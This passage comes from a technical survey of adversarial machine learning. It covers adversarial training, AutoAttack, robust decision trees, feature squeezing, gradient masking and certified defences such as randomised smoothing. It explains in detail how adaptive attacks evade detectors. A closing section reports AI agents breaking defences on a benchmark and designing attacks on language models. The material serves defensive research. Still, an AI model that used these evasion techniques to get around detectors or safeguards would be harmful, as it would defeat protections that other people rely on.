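3. Compute the network's loss on the altered images, using their true labels.
4. Update the weights to reduce that loss.
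5. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

Danskin's theorem justifies step 4 by showing that the update also reduces the worst-case loss if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in the experiments. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses, which suggests that PGD usually comes close to the worst case, although it could miss a rare, much worse perturbation.

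The attack used in training has to be strong. Networks trained on FGSM examples with large perturbations resisted FGSM but not PGD, a stronger attack. The network also has to be large, because some small networks assigned every image to the same class after adversarial training.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack with full access to the network, it classified 45.8% correctly. It classified 64.2% correctly when the attacker had to build PGD examples on a separately trained copy.

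### AutoAttack

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, since a better attack might lower it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two common reasons why PGD overestimates a network's robustness.

One weakness of the standard projected gradient descent (PGD) attack is its fixed step size. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks progress at preset points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

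The other is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. A network can become more confident without becoming more robust, simply by multiplying all its logits by a large number. Croce and Hein therefore propose a loss that such scaling doesn't affect:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

where z_y is the logit of the true class. If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero.

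AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss; Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss; FAB, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation; and the Square Attack with 5,000 queries. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 published models with no random component. They found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in 48 cases, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left one CIFAR-10 model with 89.48% robust accuracy, but with the DLR loss it reduced that to 0%. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from the reported 47.04% to 44.04% under AutoAttack. The most robust models in the comparison all used variants of adversarial training.

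### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones in July 2026. The table shows the most robust model in each category. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and the last column gives the best clean accuracy of any ordinary model on the same dataset.

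| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method from 2024 that makes a network's internal features sparser after training. No model on the leaderboard is newer than 2024. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR budget, so the two results don't show which dataset is harder to defend.

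### What data and computing power have bought

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at the same budget has risen by about 31 percentage points since the network of Mądry and colleagues. Much of the gain comes from larger networks and artificial training images. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 500 million samples, most of them produced by image generators. It reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy; the previous robust-accuracy record was 71.07%. The current leader uses the same architecture and adds MeanSparse.

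To predict how far this can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted the loss to

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training samples, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The formula helped them spend computing power better. With the same training budget as an earlier record holder, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%, about one point more.

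It also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments and assumes that training methods don't improve.

The limit may come partly from the test itself. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. By the study's criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed their labelled class. Some had become ambiguous, and others looked like a different animal or vehicle. Without those 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Because only three people judged the images,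 that closeness could be partly luck.

### Why clean accuracy falls

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however many training examples it has. Their example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with a probability of 95% and −y otherwise.
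- Many weak features each average only slightly above zero for one class and slightly below it for the other, with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. Each is almost useless alone, but their mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature to the other class's average, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1, is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't reverse that feature's sign.

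The theorem applies to every classifier for this data. If the clean error rate is at most δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

This conflict depends on the attacker's norm. Against an L1 attacker, the more accurate classifier, which averages the weak features, is also the more robust one. The 10,000 weak features of a typical input add up to 300, so the attacker needs a total change of about 300 to mislead this classifier. A change of only slightly more than 1 is enough to flip the sign of the strong feature.

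Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in handwritten digits. A linear classifier became robust to L∞ attacks without adversarial training when they trained it only on pixels that correlated well with the label. Adding pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness, as expected from the earlier comparison of classifiers with few and many features.

Adversarial training can even improve accuracy on unaltered inputs when training data is scarce, because the altered inputs act as extra examples. Tsipras and colleagues found this mainly on handwritten digits, and as the training set grew, adversarial training reduced that accuracy instead.

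The measured loss in accuracy depends on which models are compared. When Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models with exactly the same architecture, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. One robust ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its counterpart, but most of the ImageNet baselines were trained with older recipes, so newer baselines would probably widen the gaps.

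There are several replies to the claim that robustness must cost accuracy:

- **The loss can shrink.** MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, came within 4.27 points of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, closer than any other model in its category.
- **The definition may be at fault.** In 2022, Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued that a proper definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. The images that changed their apparent class in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues give some support to this view, since the usual definition penalises a classifier for noticing such a change.
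- **The lost accuracy may be worth little.** *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the conflict to shortcuts, correlations that hold in the training data but may break elsewhere. A classifier that gives them up scores lower on test data from the same source but may do better in new conditions.

None of these refutes the theorem, which covers only one kind of data. The weak features in that example carry real information about the class, so they aren't shortcuts, but an L∞ attacker can override that information. How much of the accuracy on real data depends on such features is still an open question.

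### Protection against one norm and one budget

A network trained at one perturbation budget usually also resists smaller attacks in the same norm, but larger ones can defeat it. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier at an L∞ budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that value. Training cannot help at a budget above 0.5, because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

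Accuracy falls even further when an attack uses a different norm from the one used in training. In Zhong and Liu's tests on CIFAR-10, for example, sparse attacks cut the accuracy of a network trained against L∞ attacks from 92.2% to 6.1%.

*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten RobustBench networks trained against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average "worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across norms. Robust accuracy measured under one norm can therefore hide a large weakness to attacks under another.

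A defender can train against several norms at once by letting the inner attack use whichever norm raises the loss most. The linear example shows the cost. Suppose three classifiers all give an input a score of 2, and the attacker has either an L1 budget of 0.5 or an L∞ budget of 0.25:

| Weights | Score after the L1 attack | Score after the L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
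| (3, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The third classifier has the best worst case, but against either attack it does less well than the classifier suited to that attack.

In early work on boosted decision trees, Alex Kantchelian and colleagues found that training on L0 attacks made the trees easier to evade under the L1 and L2 norms.

### Robust splitting in decision trees

Many detectors of malware, phishing and fraud use ensembles of decision trees, which have no gradient for PGD to follow. Kantchelian and colleagues developed an exact attack that writes the trees' rules as linear constraints and uses a solver to find the smallest change to an input that evades the ensemble. But the attack can take up to an hour per input, which is too long to repeat throughout training.

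*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trains decision trees with robust splitting, which picks, for each split, the feature and threshold that best separate the classes after an attack.

Suppose a feature has the values 1, 2, 3 and 5 for four legitimate inputs and 5.4 and 8 for two malicious ones, and an attacker can raise any value by 0.5 or lower it by 1. Without an attack, a threshold of 5.2 classifies all six inputs correctly. But the attacker can raise 5 to 5.5 and lower 5.4 to 4.4, which leaves only four classified correctly. A threshold of 3.75 misclassifies the input at 5 even without an attack, but the attacker can't move any input across it, so the other five stay correct.

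For each possible threshold, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the training inputs close enough to the threshold for an attacker to move them across it.
2. Place the other inputs on the side where they belong.
3. Take the uncertain inputs one at a time and put each on whichever side makes the split worse.
4. Score the split that results.

It then uses the feature and threshold with the best score. Step 3 is a shortcut, since checking every combination of 20 uncertain inputs would mean scoring more than a million splits.

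The table compares ordinary and robust gradient-boosted trees. The distance is the trees' hardness of evasion in L∞, found with the exact attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.8% | 99.3% | 0.219 | 0.441 |
| RNA sequences (cod-rna) | 96.5% | 89.6% | 0.034 | 0.066 |
| Engine misfires (ijcnn1) | 97.9% | 93.7% | 0.027 | 0.046 |
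| Digits 2 and 6 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0.061 | 0.332 |

Evading the robust trees required changes that were, on average, 2.78 times as large as for ordinary trees and 1.25 times as large as for an earlier robust-splitting method. The robust trees' loss of accuracy on ijcnn1 is worse than it looks, because 90.5% of the test inputs belong to one class, and always guessing that class would be only about three percentage points less accurate.

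### Giving each feature its own price

An L∞ budget assumes that every feature is equally easy to change in both directions. Chen and colleagues replace it with a separate range for each feature:

from xⱼ − lⱼ to xⱼ + hⱼ

where lⱼ and hⱼ are the largest decrease and increase the attacker can afford. They tested this on Twitter spam, using 25 features of the accounts and of the links they post. They rated the cost of raising and lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. A spammer can easily add hashtags, for example, but can hardly shorten the distance between the servers that a link passes through, because she uses whatever machines she can get.

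M2 was trained against an attacker who could change a feature by 12% of its maximum if the cost was negligible, 6% if it was low, 3% if it was medium and not at all if it was high. The test attacker knew the whole model and minimised her total cost, which was 1, 2 or 4 per unit of change for the first three levels. She could not change high-cost features. M6 was trained with similar cost-based limits, while C1 and C3 were trained using the earlier splitting method with the same L∞ budget for every feature.

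| Model | Assumed limits | Accuracy | False positive rate | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| M2 | By price | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| M6 | By price | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |
| C1 | 0.03 for every feature | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| C3 | 0.10 for every feature | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |

Evading M2 was 10.6 times as expensive as evading the ordinary model, but M2 also wrongly flagged more than four times as many legitimate tweets. M6 offered nearly the same protection with fewer false alarms. C3, which ignores prices, was the most expensive model to evade, but it flagged about one in eight legitimate tweets. Accounting for prices therefore seems to give a better balance between security and accuracy, but not the greatest security. This conclusion is uncertain because C1 and C3 also used a different splitting algorithm.

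Training against a stronger attacker didn't always help. A model trained with ranges almost three times as wide as M2's had an evasion cost of only 0.034, and its accuracy was lower too.

### What the defender has to guess

Adversarial training doesn't rely on keeping the model secret. AutoAttack's gradient attacks and the exact attack on trees both have full access to the model, so the robust accuracies and evasion costs above already account for attackers with this access.

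The defender has to guess which changes the attacker can make. Chen and colleagues illustrate a wrong guess with four inputs and two features. A split designed for an attacker who can change both features by up to the same amount (an L∞ bound) classifies three of the four inputs correctly, even under that attack. But if one feature is easier to raise than the defender assumed, the attacker can move another input across the split, and only two remain correct. A split based on how hard each feature actually is to raise or lower classifies all four correctly, with or without the attack.

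A defender may need only a rough estimate of what it costs attackers to change each feature. Chen and colleagues also tested M2 against three attackers whose costs differed from those used to train it, and evading M2 still cost 7 to 9 times as much as evading the ordinary model. However, all the sets of costs ranked the features in the same order. If an attacker finds a cheap way to change a feature rated as expensive, for example by getting a supply of servers close together, the model will have learned to rely on that feature.

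## Feature squeezing and attackers who know the defence

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a defence that needs less computing power than adversarial training and leaves the trained classifier unchanged. The defender makes a coarser copy of each input, runs the classifier on both versions, and rejects the input if the two predictions differ too much. A legitimate image should get nearly the same prediction either way, but coarsening may undo the small, precise changes of an attack.

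### How squeezing works

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of squeezer on images:

- **Reducing the bit depth** rounds each pixel to fewer possible values. An 8-bit grey pixel has 256 possible values, while a 1-bit pixel is either black or white. Rounding removes the small changes of a dense attack.
- **Smoothing** makes pixels more alike. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, such as 2 × 2 pixels, which removes the isolated large changes of a sparse attack. Another filter, non-local means, averages similar patches from a wider area.

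The detector compares the class probabilities p before and after squeezing:

score = ‖p(x) − p(squeezed x)‖₁

The score lies between 0 and 2. If there are several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score. The defender sets the threshold using only legitimate images, so that no more than 5% of them score above it.

For example, suppose that a classifier reads four pixels, each between 0 and 1, and chooses between classes A and B. The probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^−g), where

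g(x) = 4x₁ − 4x₂ − 4x₃ + 4x₄ − 4

The table shows what 1-bit rounding does to an image of class A and to three altered versions:

| Image | Pixels | Probability of A | Rounded pixels | Probability of A after rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.917 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.982 | 0.13 |
| Every pixel changed by 0.3 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.083 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.982 | 1.80 |
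| Two pixels changed by 0.9 | (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.008 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| Every pixel changed by 0.41 | (0.49, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49) | 0.015 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | Below 0.001 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts the original and rejects the change of 0.3. It misses the sparse attack, because rounding doesn't reverse large changes. It also misses the last attack, which moves every pixel just past the rounding cutoff of 0.5. Without the detector, changing every pixel by slightly more than 0.15 would be enough to evade the classifier, so squeezing makes a dense attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

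Squeezing coarsens features but does not remove them. The classifier in the example still uses all four pixels, although each rounded pixel has only two possible values. Findings about classifiers with fewer features therefore don't apply directly to squeezing. A closer parallel is PDFRate-B, the PDF detector that keeps all 135 features but records only whether each is zero.

### Results against attackers who don't know about the detector

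Xu and colleagues tested up to 11 attacks on each of three datasets, using 100 correctly classified images per dataset. The attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the squeezing. The detection rate below is the share of successful attacks that the detector flagged.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit depth, median filter | 98.2% | 4.0% |
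| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit depth, median filter, non-local means | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit depth, median filter, non-local means | 85.9% | 8.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 98% to 100% of images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attacks, but only 55% for BIM and 21% for FGSM. Xu and colleagues were surprised that these older attacks were harder to detect, and suspected it was because they make larger changes. If so, an attacker might evade the detector just by making larger changes.

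Sharma and Chen (2018) tested this in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*. They ran standard attacks without adapting them to the squeezers, but required the wrong class to lead by a larger margin, κ, measured in logits. An image the classifier gets wrong by a large margin is more likely to stay misclassified after squeezing. The table shows results for the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack against the CIFAR-10 detector on 100 random images.

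| Required lead κ | Success rate | Average L2 change | Average L∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.24 |

On MNIST, the success rate rose from 0% at κ = 10 to 87% at κ = 40. Sharma and Chen considered the changes to most of their images visually minor. But an L∞ change of 0.13 is about four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so these results don't show that the detector fails within that budget.

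### Attacks designed for the detector

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, gave the attacker full knowledge of the squeezing. An attacker can treat a median filter as part of the network when computing gradients. Rounding is harder to attack because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore followed the gradient of the network without rounding, checked after each step whether the rounded image was also misclassified, and restarted from several random points.

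The attack on the combined detector followed the gradients for the original and smoothed images together and kept only results that scored below the detector's threshold. The attacks in the table succeeded on every image that the classifier had originally got right. The figures are average L2 changes.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Reduced bit depth (1 bit, 3 bits) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
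| Median filter (3 × 3, 2 × 2) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Smoothing gave no protection on its own and added little or nothing when combined with rounding. Warren He and colleagues also found little benefit from combining three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10, which raised the average L2 change an attacker needed from 0.11 to 0.18. Images altered to evade one of these detectors often evaded the others too, which helps explain why combining them did so little.

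Xu and colleagues replied that He and colleagues had attacked an earlier version of the detector, which had a threshold of 0.3076. Their final MNIST detector used a threshold of 0.0029. The same attack succeeded against this detector on 68% of images when any wrong class would do and on 24% when the target was the least likely class. The attack also produced many images that looked suspicious. When changes were limited to 0.3 in L∞, the success rates fell to 1% and 0%.

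The limit helps the detector on MNIST because most pixels are nearly black or white, and a change of 0.3 can't move them across the rounding cutoff. But Xu and colleagues seem to have clipped the changes after the attack finished. An attack that took the limit into account throughout might do better.

Choosing the rounding cutoff at random for each prediction reduced the untargeted attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. Optimising against three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, but made the attacker's changes even larger.

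### Ten detectors

Other detectors had similar problems. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers, and all ten failed against an attacker with perfect knowledge. Five made evasion no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. Tramèr later proved that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, which makes these failures less surprising.

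To attack a classifier and a detector together, Carlini and Wagner added a class for "detected" and gave it the logit

(D(x) + 1) × highest ordinary logit

where D(x) is positive if the detector rejects the input. If the highest ordinary logit is 8 and D(x) is 0.5, the new class has a logit of 12 and wins. If D(x) is −0.5, its logit is 4 and it loses. An ordinary attack aimed at a wrong class other than "detected" then fools both models.

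This objective didn't always work. One detector, which measures how much a network's predictions vary when some of its neurons are randomly switched off, still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner had to design a different objective to defeat it, and the detector would have looked fairly robust if they had tried only the first.

The original tests of these detectors were misleading for several reasons:

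- **The attacks were weak.** A detector by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of images altered by FGSM or JSMA. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack it caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%, even though the attacker did not know about it.
- **The dataset was unusual.** Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel found a statistical difference between ordinary and altered digits. It arose because the border pixels of MNIST images are almost always black and typical attacks brighten them slightly. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10.
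- **The baseline was easy to evade.** Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the 784 pixels of a digit to a few combined features. With 25 features, evading a simple network took an L2 change almost three times as large as with 784. But an ordinary convolutional network, the usual type for images, was harder to evade without any defence, and reducing its input in the same way did not help.

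The last case is also relevant to whether using fewer features makes a classifier more secure. The gain depended on the type of network, so testing only one type would not have shown whether the method helps in general.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks the gradient if it deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without making successful perturbations much rarer or larger. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the leading machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. The designers claimed that all nine resisted attackers with full access, but none had a proof of robustness. Seven relied on masking, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and one partially, within the budgets their designers had set.

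They found three types of masking and a way around each:

| Cause | Example | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no useful gradient | Rounding pixels | Use the real step to compute the output, but a smooth approximation to compute the gradient |
| Random changes to the input or network | Resizing each image at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A very long chain of computation, whose gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes | Repeatedly adjusting an image before classifying it | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the chain |

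In the four-pixel example, rounding turns (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9) into (1, 0, 0, 1). A small change to any pixel leaves the rounded image the same, so the true gradient is zero. In the first attack, the attacker computes the gradient as if rounding did nothing. She gets (4, −4, −4, 4) and uses it to choose which way to move each pixel, continuing until the pixels cross the cutoff. Athalye and colleagues used this method to defeat bit-depth reduction on ImageNet.

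Athalye and colleagues also defeated thermometer encoding, another way of coarsening pixels. With ten levels, it turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000. Jacob Buckman and colleagues, who designed it, combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye's group reduced this to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. The encoding had made the adversarial training less effective because the attack used in training worked poorly against it.

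Designers of other defences had tested them with attacks that used too little computation. One team tested a randomised network with an attack that took a single gradient step. Another team, whose defence resized images at random, called a stronger attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Several signs suggest that a defence is masking the gradient:

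- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random sampling finds successful changes where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate, or an unlimited one doesn't bring it to 100%.

The second sign appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding. Images altered to fool a different network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own attack, with full access, reduced it only to 80%. A similar sign appeared when the Square Attack did far better than PGD on an MNIST network under an L2 budget.

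### What an adequate evaluation requires

After these results, researchers began to test proposed defences against adaptive attacks, but many of the attacks were still too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 defences from leading conferences. The designers of all 13 had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, but the paper found those tests incomplete. No single attack strategy would have defeated every defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) similarly found that tests with fixed attacks often overestimate how well defences for AI agents stop malicious instructions hidden in the data the agents read.

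Athalye and colleagues recommend that designers state the attacker's knowledge and budget precisely, so that others can test the claim. Designers must create an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, and a new one if they then change the defence. They should not artificially limit the number of attack steps, since a defence isn't more robust just because the attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

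Evaluators should count a classifier as robust on an image only if every attack fails on that image. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, reporting them separately gives 50% robust accuracy for each, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image. AutoAttack counts results in this way, but its attacks are fixed, so a defence with an unusual component may still need an attack designed for it.

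### When attackers know less

Some defenders object that real attackers rarely have full access, so a test that gives the attacker only partial knowledge may suit their system better. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, such as the model's weights or the random numbers it draws. But they argue that a convincing test should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training algorithm.

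The evidence suggests secrecy alone gives little protection. Carlini and Wagner tested one detector by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues against an attacker who knew its design but had to train her own copy on different data. She succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence, and her changes were only 4% larger. Sharma and Chen's attacks evaded feature squeezing without using any knowledge of it.

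Partial knowledge matters more when the attacker has to experiment on the live system. Xu and colleagues point out that an online service can block users whose failed attacks it detects. Their CIFAR-10 detector flagged 22% of failed attacks and 4.9% of legitimate images. If each result is independent, ten failed attacks have a 92% chance of raising at least one alarm, but ten legitimate images also have a 40% chance. The operator would therefore have to look for repeated alarms. This could hinder an attacker who sends thousands of queries, but not one who prepares her input on a surrogate model and sends it once.

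### AI agents that attack defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested how far AI agents could automate them. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research code and 24 that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images to alter within an L∞ budget (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The agent breaks the defence if accuracy falls below half its original value.

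| Agent | Exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The preprint is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on research code. It gives 13% in the abstract, 6 of 51 (12%) in the text and 9 of 51 (about 17%) in a caption.

An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust, because software problems caused many of the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research implementations to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, and broke 11. No agent in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

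All these results come from models released by mid-2025, and newer agents would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The attacks need full access to the model they are optimised on, but they also transferred to other models.

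## Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes a classifier's prediction for a particular input. The proof therefore holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how she searches for a perturbation. It gives no guarantee against larger perturbations, and a budget set in one norm may cover only very small perturbations measured in another.

For a linear classifier, the minimum cost of evasion is already an exact certificate. Other classifiers need more elaborate proofs.

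Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a certificate shows a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a detector labels a malicious file benign, a certificate only guarantees that similar files get the same wrong label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with both a correct prediction and a certificate at the stated budget. This is a lower limit on a classifier's robust accuracy, while its accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit.

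### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a certifiable classifier out of any existing one:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature.
2. Run the existing classifier on all the copies and output the most common class.
3. Estimate pA, the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and pB, the probability that it gets the runner-up.
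4. Compute the L2 radius within which the output can't change:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst case is a classifier with a straight boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, pA falls to

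Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.5 can lower pA from 90% to 61%, and a change of 0.64 can lower it to 50%, where the majority may flip. The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it works for networks of any size. No proof that uses only pA and pB can give a larger radius.

In practice, pA has to be estimated from a sample. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to pick the class and 10,000 more to find a lower limit on pA, with a 0.1% chance of error. If the limit is below 0.5, the classifier abstains. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same class, the limit is only about 0.9993, so with σ = 0.25 the radius can't exceed about 0.80.

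Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, object that even a 0.1% error rate is too high for security-critical uses. They add that classifying thousands of copies of each image takes so much computation that most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer.

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results with the best σ for each budget.

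| L2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

An L2 budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change one value by the full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

Newer systems remove the noise before classifying the copies. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are highly effective for this, according to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to reach 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 0.5.

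Some methods are faster because their proofs are less general. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 budget of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it tested. But the new method calculates the effect of noise as if the model were linear near each input, so the reliability of these figures depends on how accurate that approximation is.

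### Randomised ablation

Gaussian noise protects poorly against an attacker who makes large changes to a few features. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) instead hides most of the features. Each copy of the input keeps k randomly chosen features out of d and replaces the rest with a marker for "missing". The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction, as with Gaussian noise.

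As in the random subspace method, an attacker who changes ρ features affects only the votes that use at least one of them. Each class's share of the vote therefore shifts by at most

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a digit with 784 pixels, of which each copy keeps 45, about 62% of the copies contain none of any eight given pixels. Δ is then 0.38, so if more than 88% of copies vote for one class, no change to eight pixels can take away its majority.

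| Data | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Ordinary network | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

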